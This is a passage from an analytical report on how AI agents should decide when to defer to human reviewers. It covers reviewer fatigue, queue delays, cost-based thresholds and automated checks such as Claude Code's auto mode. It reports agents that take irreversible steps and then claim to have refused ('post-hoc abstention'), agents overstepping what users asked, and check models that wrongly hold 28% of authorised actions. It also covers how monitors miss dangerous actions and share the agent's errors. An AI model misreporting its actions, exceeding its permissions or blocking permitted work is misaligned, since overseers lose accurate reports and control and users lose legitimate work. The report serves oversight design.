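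The curve is calculated from the fatigue formula, not measured on people. Turan acknowledges this and adds that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the true figures would be worse. The study also reports how far three language-model reviewers, told respectively to be cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance, agreed about which actions were risky. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This is weak evidence of how human reviewers would differ, but it suggests that the share of "dangerous" actions in the table depends heavily on who labelled them.

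### Rules that take the reviewer's load into account

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, who call their method FALCON. Most earlier work on learning to defer treats the human's accuracy as fixed. In FALCON's simulations it rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

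accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m))).

Here ρ is the number of cases the human has already handled, m is the number at which half of the decline has happened, and k is the steepness of the decline. With the settings from one of the paper's examples and a session of 200 images, the human starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 images, and falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

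Each deferral now affects later ones, so the system can't judge a case in isolation. FALCON takes both the image and ρ as inputs and learns by trial and error which images to hand over. Training rewards correct answers and penalizes the system if the human's share of the work falls outside a chosen range. The system can learn to save a fresh human for hard images and to rely on the classifier once the human is tired.

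Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100, where the classifier alone was right 65% of the time. The table shows accuracy averaged across all levels of coverage, for simulated humans whose specific fatigue curves were not used in training.

| Simulated human | Best method that ignores fatigue | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% throughout | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Tires gradually | 71.6% | 76.2% |
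| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images | 67.5% | 71.7% |

FALCON also wins when the human barely tires, so fatigue doesn't explain all of its advantage. But fatigue does explain why an intermediate deferral rate was best. Sharing the work between the human and the classifier beat either alone when the human tired, but showed no advantage over the better of the two when the human stayed fresh.

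These humans are all simulated, and every image tires them equally. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases probably tire people more. If so, an agent that sends only its hardest cases would tire the reviewer faster than the count ρ suggests.

A simpler approach is to limit the number of cases each person gets. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) does this with DeCCaF, a system designed with fraud analysts in mind. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging a given case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once, such as a day's cases, to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. Assigning cases one at a time could fill the best analyst's day with cases that a colleague would have handled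 equally well.

In tests on synthetic bank-account applications with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. In one typical setting, the cost per 100 flagged applications was 3.40 with DeCCaF, 3.63 with an earlier method that assigned cases one by one, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.58 with the classifier alone.

In DeCCaF, the limits are fixed in advance, and an analyst's hundredth case gets the same quality of review as the first. A limit of 300 claims would protect the insurer from the worst overload, letting through 127 errors instead of 202. But it would also stop the agent from sending the next 100 claims. Half of those are wrong, and they are worth sending even to a reviewer who is starting to tire.

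Alves and colleagues also object to training the classifier and the deferral rule together, as Mozannar and Sontag did, because joint training can leave the classifier inaccurate on the cases it would normally defer. If too few reviewers are available, the classifier has to decide those cases itself. The same would happen if a surge in deferrals filled the reviewers' queue.

### When the cost is waiting

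Reviewers who stay accurate under pressure may still answer late, as Waymo's assistants did. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study platforms where harmful posts remain visible while they wait for review. They cite Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically send a post to a person if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This creates long delays at busy times and leaves reviewers idle at quiet times while the software makes mistakes they could have prevented.

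The rule compares two losses for each post. One is the expected harm if the software decides alone, added up over the time people will see the post. The other is the delay an extra review would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. The post goes to a person only if the first loss, after weighting, is larger. The same post may therefore get a review at 3 a.m., when few similar posts are waiting, but not during an election debate, when many are.

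Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate the best confidence threshold for deferring when a language model's questions wait in a shared queue for human experts. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 for each round a question waits in the queue. The experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. Without the waiting penalty, the model should defer whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. By their formulas, if no more questions arrived, the threshold would be 69% with an empty queue and 27% with five questions waiting. Further arrivals lower both figures, because each deferral also delays the questions behind it.

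The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown at first, and only the experts' answers reveal it. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the answers so far, so it defers more at the start and less as evidence accumulates. An algorithm that relies on early results can wrongly rate the model as reliable, stop deferring, and never receive the answers that would correct the error.

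They tested this on medical exam questions and measured confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. Agreement was almost useless for predicting accuracy unless all 20 answers matched, and even then the better of two models was right only 79% of the time. Treating the agreement score as the probability of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as using the best version of their algorithm.

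The study assumes that experts are always right and that every question takes them equally long on average, and it leaves longer reviews for harder questions to future work. The system can also only answer a question or queue it for an expert. When the queue is long, it answers questions it would otherwise have sent to an expert. That may be tolerable for exam questions but not for deleting a company's records, where an agent also needs the option of leaving the records alone until an expert is free.

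### How well measurements support the curve

The closest real test comes from laboratories that screen cervical smears for abnormal cells, where an imaging system selects parts of each slide for a technologist to examine, much as an agent selects cases for a reviewer. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied three technologists as they increased their output in stages, and found that accuracy dropped significantly above 100 slides per day. Most of the cases the technologists missed had abnormal cells in at least one of the areas the machine had shown them.

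*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research by Elsheikh in which, when the time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3% and the rate of false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. Although each slide got a worse review, a technologist working at the faster pace would still report slightly more abnormal slides an hour, about 1.35 instead of 1.25. These technologists had therefore not reached the point at which reviewing more slides leads to fewer findings. An agent's reviewer may reach it sooner, because an agent that ranks its cases well defers its likeliest errors first, so each further case it defers is less likely to be wrong.

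In the mammogram readings that Zhang and colleagues used to check their curve, radiologists' detection rate fell similarly, from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. This loss of accuracy is real, but again far too small for radiologists to find fewer cancers in 100 readings than in 50.

Other evidence suggests that the daily total may be the wrong measure. Ancker and colleagues blamed repeated and simultaneous reminders rather than workload, and they cite an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. If reviewers of agents respond the same way, 400 distinct requests spread over a day might do less harm than 100 near-identical ones in an hour.

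Some regulators limit workload without knowing exactly how accuracy changes with it. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes US rules that allow a technologist at most 100 slides in an eight-hour day and 12.5 an hour. The Food and Drug Administration raised the daily limit to 200 for people using the imaging system, but Elsheikh and colleagues saw accuracy fall when workload exceeded half that limit.

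An insurer could measure how its own reviewer's catch rate changes with workload. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking any the reviewer approves before they take effect. Distinguishing a 95% catch rate from an 85% one would take about 150 planted errors at each workload. The insurer would have to include some very busy days, because on ordinary days the agent sends only 50 claims, too few to tire the reviewer enough to show a decline.

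### Why shift is the hardest case

A flood raises both the number of requests and the share that are wrong, and unfamiliar claims probably take longer to check. The reviewer's capacity doesn't grow to match. In the last column below, each flood claim takes twice as long as an ordinary one, so the reviewer starts to tire after 150 claims and tires twice as fast.

| With the threshold at 90% | Ordinary claims | Flood claims | Flood claims that take twice as long |
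|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Errors among them | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 95% | 85% | 45% |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 1 | 30 | 110 |
| Errors nobody reviews | 15.5 | 69 | 69 |

These changes multiply each other's effects. A drop of one percentage point in the catch rate lets through another 0.2 errors when the queue contains 20, and another 2 when it contains 200. The catch rate also drops on the same days that the queue fills with errors, so a yearly average would hide most of the damage.

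If claims take twice as long to review, the safest number to send falls from 400 to about 312, and 171 errors get through. The assumed catch rate reaches zero at 625 requests, so recalibrating the agent, which would make it send 700, would be no safer than having no reviewer. A rule that responds to unfamiliar cases only by asking for review more often would work worst when the insurer most needs it.

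*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure. The insurer may not notice it, because the reviewer still answers every request and the records show a human decision on each one.

When agents share a reviewer, a surge in claims from one agent also weakens the review of the others' work. Suppose six agents each send the same person 50 ordinary claims a day, 300 in total. If a flood hits the region one agent covers, the total rises to 650 and the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 95% to 60%, even if flood claims take no longer to check. The other five agents are as accurate and well calibrated as before, but the reviewer now misses 40 of their errors a day instead of 5.

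## Ways to ask less often without losing the protection

The insurer's reviewer starts to tire after 300 claims a day. During a flood the agent sends 400, and with corrected confidence figures it would send 700. The insurer could hire more reviewers, but on the day of a flood it won't easily find people who know flood claims. It can also reduce the number of requests, either by choosing them better or by having software handle some of them.

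### Asking by what an error would cost

The agent can also ask less often if its threshold depends on the cost of an error, as with the scratched door and the written-off van earlier. Suppose the 10-unit cost of a wrong flood settlement is an average. At each level of confidence, four flood claims in five are small, and an error on one of them costs 3 units. The fifth is large, and an error on it costs 38. The thresholds are then 67% for small claims and 97.4% for large ones. The agent can settle small claims that it gets right 80% of the time, but it has to hand over every large claim, even those it gets right 97% of the time.

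If the reviewer tires, the agent also needs to limit how many claims it sends. It can rank claims by expected loss, (1 − p) × c_w, and send only the top 300. A large claim with an 80% chance of being right then ranks above a small one with a 50% chance, because their expected losses are 7.6 and 1.5 units. The table uses corrected confidence figures.

| Claims sent to the reviewer | Requests | Total cost, perfect reviewer | Total cost, tiring reviewer |
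|---|---|---|---|
| All claims below 90% | 700 | 790 | 1,960 |
| Small claims below 67% and all large claims | 520 | 686 | 1,367 |
| The 300 claims with the highest expected loss | 300 | 774 | 885 |

With the tiring reviewer, the last policy lets through more errors than the first, about 144 instead of 126. But only 4 of them are on large claims, compared with 25 under the first policy.

Practical guides recommend cruder versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions can only add requests, so this rule saves work only if the designer lowers the success threshold for everything else. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) sorts software changes into three levels. A person must approve changes that other programs depend on, the agent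 can make moderate additions that someone reviews later, and purely internal changes need no review. Reviewing a change later takes as much of the person's time as approving it beforehand, but the agent doesn't have to wait. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that too few categories lead to blocks on safe actions, while too many are hard to maintain.

After a distribution shift, an agent can often recognise high stakes more easily than its own errors. An agent that has never seen a flooded car can still tell that a payment is large. Even if its confidence figures are still the old, overconfident ones, a 97.4% threshold would send the reviewer every large claim at 95% confidence, including the 12 that are wrong.

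But an agent can misjudge stakes too. Anthropic lists mistaking a shared resource for a test copy as one cause of dangerous actions by agents. A designer can reduce this risk by labeling each resource with its stakes instead of asking the agent to estimate them. The check also has to come before the first irreversible step. Liu and colleagues describe "post-hoc abstention", in which an agent takes such a step and then claims to have refused the task.

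### Undo and containment

A designer can also reduce the harm that errors do. If tests catch 80% of a coding agent's errors while they are still easy to repair, its confidence threshold for acting alone falls from 90% to 64%, as calculated earlier. An undo function has the same effect if someone notices the error in time. If people or tests notice only 40% of errors after a shift, the average loss from an error rises from the equivalent of 2.8 reviews to 6.4, and the threshold should rise to 84%. An agent that kept the 64% threshold would act alone on many decisions it should hand over.

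In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit most files inside a project without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits through version control.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes one that lets Claude Code read files and write inside its workspace but blocks network access by default. This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* adds that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access to be effective.

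The boundary doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, so it works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But it doesn't protect anything inside the workspace, and it can't replace review when the task is to change something outside it, such as paying a customer. An insurer could get part of the protection by capping the agent's daily payments or holding each one for two days.

### One approval for a whole plan

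An agent that asks permission at every step of a 50-step task makes 50 requests. An agent that asks for approval of a plan, and asks again only when a step departs from it, makes about two requests if 2% of steps depart. If a distribution shift raises that share to 20%, it makes about 11.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user can then let an automated check review the remaining actions, approve each edit by hand, or send the plan back. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they seem to read the plans. Plan review is also a good time for the agent to ask about the goal, because Gulati and colleagues found such questions useful mainly at the start of a task.

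The main weakness of approving a plan in advance is that the agent writes it before encountering most of the surprises. Someone may approve a sensible plan to edit a folder that later turns out to be read-only. *HiL-Bench* found that most missing information becomes apparent only after work begins. The approval should therefore lapse when the facts behind it change. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that GitHub's approval rules tie an approval to the exact code change, but not to the evidence, policy version or sequence of steps behind it. If the insurer approved a plan to repair 300 flooded cars and then lowered its write-off limit, a rule like GitHub's would leave the approval in force.

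A broad approval can also seem to cover more than the user meant. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had allowed and found that the check had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Anthropic also warns that the check may lose a limit the user stated, because it rereads those limits from the conversation and the software condenses long sessions. A fixed rule that blocks the action doesn't have this problem.

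### A stronger model before the human

A small model can pass its doubtful cases to a larger one, leaving people only what remains. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, calculates when the small model should do this partway through an answer. If it would otherwise finish alone, it should escalate when its chance of being right is below

q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L.

Here q is the chance that the stronger model gets the answer right, γ the cost of using it, L the loss from a wrong answer, and κ the cost of each of the T − t steps the small model still has to take. The first two terms match the rule for a fallible reviewer, and the third reflects the work saved by stopping early. Shaikh also derives a better rule that allows for what the model may learn by continuing another step.

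For the insurer, a stronger model that costs 0.1 units and gets 80% of doubtful claims right would be an improvement on an agent that gets 50% right. But it still shouldn't settle all those claims alone, because its errors would cost an average of 2 units per claim, which is more than the price of a review. It reduces requests to people only if its confidence can identify claims that it gets right more than 90% of the time.

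Shaikh tested a simplified version on 257 short programming tasks with two models from the same family. The smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger 80.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. Together, the two models generated slightly less text than the smaller model would have alone, because it abandoned failing attempts early. That comparison ignores the higher price of the larger model's text, and no human took over the tasks that both models failed.

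In the same paper, Shaikh simulated the effect of overconfidence on this arrangement by disguising up to 30% of the small model's failures as successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An operator who watched only the number of requests would have thought the system was improving.

### An automated check before the human

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project skip this review. A fast filter that leans towards blocking checks the rest, and any action it flags gets a slower review with written reasoning. The reviewing model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which are the kind of argument that swayed the specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment.

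Anthropic tested this design in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower review reduced that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the review also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

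When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, usually without asking the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, each independently of the others, the chance of three wrong blocks in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, so a run of blocks almost certainly has a common cause. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the check lacks information about the user's systems. The limit therefore alerts the user to unfamiliar surroundings, but only if the check responds to them by blocking actions.

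Filtering also changes what people see. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the error rates above, the check blocks about 8 of these and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see 48 instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, so they would have much more reason to read carefully. If they still approved half of the dangerous actions they saw, about 6 of the 10 would go through, compared with 2 if nobody could override the check. People who reviewed everything, with the catch rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers, would let through nearly 9.

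Other models used as checks block far too many authorised actions. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) gave 30 model set-ups 106 workplace decisions about whether to let an action proceed or hold it for review. The models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. They were right on 98.5% of cases based on well-known incidents, but on only 63.8% of similar-looking cases where the evidence showed the action was safe, because the resemblance led them to ask for needless reviews. In one such case, an agent wanted to send a single debt notice, and signed records confirmed that it was lawful. 24 of the 30 set-ups held the notice, which resembled a scandal over unlawful mass debt notices. Serdar and Mertayak didn't include dangerous actions that resemble well-known safe ones.

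### What auto mode's field data show

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The check may not explain the whole increase, because auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had built a similar system in which a small model approved 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person.

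In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, described earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

These figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who does that when he works on live infrastructure. Manual sessions could then contain more serious harm even if the two methods protected people equally well.

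The figures are also percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates, but suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 260 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Both groups would then have about six seriously harmful flagged sessions per 10,000. Anthropic also used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A fair test would assign similar sessions to each mode at random and look for harm in all of them.

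Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure by hand.

### When the second model makes the same mistakes

The main objection to using a stronger model or an automated check is that it may fail on the same unfamiliar cases as the agent. If it does, asking humans less often would let more errors go unnoticed.

The agent assigns 95% confidence to its settlements of 300 flood claims but gets 60 wrong. The insurer has a second model settle the same claims and sends a claim to the reviewer only if the two settlements differ. The second model also gets 60 wrong, and when both are wrong on a claim, they choose the same settlement.

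| How the errors overlap | Requests to the reviewer | Errors nobody sees | Error rate among settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 96 | 12 | 5.9% |
| Second model repeats 70% of the agent's errors | 36 | 42 | 15.9% |

The overlap reduces requests by more than half but pushes the error rate above the 10% break-even point, so the insurer would do better to have people review all 300 claims.

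Real models do share errors. In Shaikh's test, the larger model failed 19.1% of all tasks but 44.3% of those the smaller one had failed. Some tasks are harder for all models, but models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

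Choosing a better second model may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that using different providers is weak evidence that models fail independently, so an operator has to measure the overlap.

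Defenders of automated checks reply that the checks should be compared with how human reviewers actually behave. A check that shares half of the agent's blind spots may still stop more errors than a person who approves nearly everything. This argument is persuasive for clearly dangerous commands, where Anthropic's check did far better than its testers, but less so for unfamiliar or ambiguous cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the target, extent or risk of an action unclear, and the check missed most of the actions that went too far. Anthropic's testers also missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown, but nobody has tested both people and automated checks on both sets of cases.

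To settle the question, researchers would have to mix errors that agents really make after a shift with harmless actions, and give them all to both the automated check and people working at their normal pace. They would then compare the share of errors each misses and the share of harmless actions each stops. About 80 errors from familiar work and 80 from unfamiliar work would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 40% one. Researchers would need real outcomes or careful expert review to determine which actions were errors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that even a simulator's results are no guarantee of physical results until someone has measured the simulator's errors against them.

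### When nobody can answer

An agent working unattended needs a way to handle decisions it can't hand to a person. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that refuses any action that would require a permission prompt and continues with whatever the user has already permitted. In auto mode, repeated blocks used to end a run when there was no way to ask a person. Anthropic now has the agent skip the blocked action and keep working.

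Refusing to act is a safe default only if waiting does little harm. In the earlier example of a wet car stuck between two garages, the delay added a loss of 4 units to the 1 unit for review, which lowered the agent's threshold for acting to 50%. If the agent can move the car to dry storage for 2 units and wait there safely, the total loss from deferring falls from 5 units to 3, and the threshold rises to 70%. A good default lets the agent be more cautious, but the insurer has to arrange the storage before the flood.

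A default that is safe when one agent follows it can also cause harm when many do, as when Waymo's cars stopped to wait for answers during the San Francisco blackout. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis blocked others, so freeing one could require moving another first. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software didn't appear to be at fault.

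Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. It now tells the cars about power cuts, which removes needless requests if the cars handle dark junctions well, but would also remove useful ones if they don't.

### Withdrawing the agent

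If requests keep rising, the operator can take the agent off the work. The deferral rate at which this makes sense depends on how many errors the agent makes alone. Let d be the deferral rate, R the selective risk, and f the cost of running and auditing the agent, as a fraction of a review per claim. Compared with having people review everything, the agent saves money only if

(1 − d) × (1 − R × c_w/c_l) > f.

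With f at 0.1 and an error costing 10 reviews, the limits are:

| Selective risk | Deferral rate above which the agent saves nothing |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 88% |
| 3% | 86% |
| 8% | 50% |
| 9% or more | no rate is low enough |

A single limit on the deferral rate is not enough. On uncorrected flood claims, the agent's 40% deferral rate looks acceptable, but its selective risk is 11.5%, so the insurer should withdraw the agent. The insurer should also check any unexpected fall in requests, since overconfidence can cause one.

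Waymo could pause its service, tell the cars to park and bring them back to their depots in waves, but an insurer that withdraws its agent still has to settle the claims. Sending all 1,000 to one tired reviewer would be worse than leaving the agent in place, but the insurer can narrow the agent's scope instead. On the mixed day with 500 ordinary and 500 flood claims, it could take the agent off flood claims and keep the 90% threshold for the others. The total cost would be about 603 with a perfect reviewer, compared with 648 if nothing changed. The insurer would need a way to recognise flood claims, but no checked answers about them. It would also have 525 requests to review, so it would need a second reviewer or would have to let less urgent claims wait.

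The insurer also needs a rule for bringing the agent back. A withdrawn agent makes no requests, so the insurer has no deferral rate to base the rule on. But the agent can keep proposing settlements that nobody sees until a person has decided the claim independently. The insurer then has correct answers to compare with the proposals at every level of confidence, including the 95% level where most of the unseen errors were. The agent can return to flood claims once its selective risk, measured against those answers at a deferral rate the reviewers can handle, is low enough to pass the test above.
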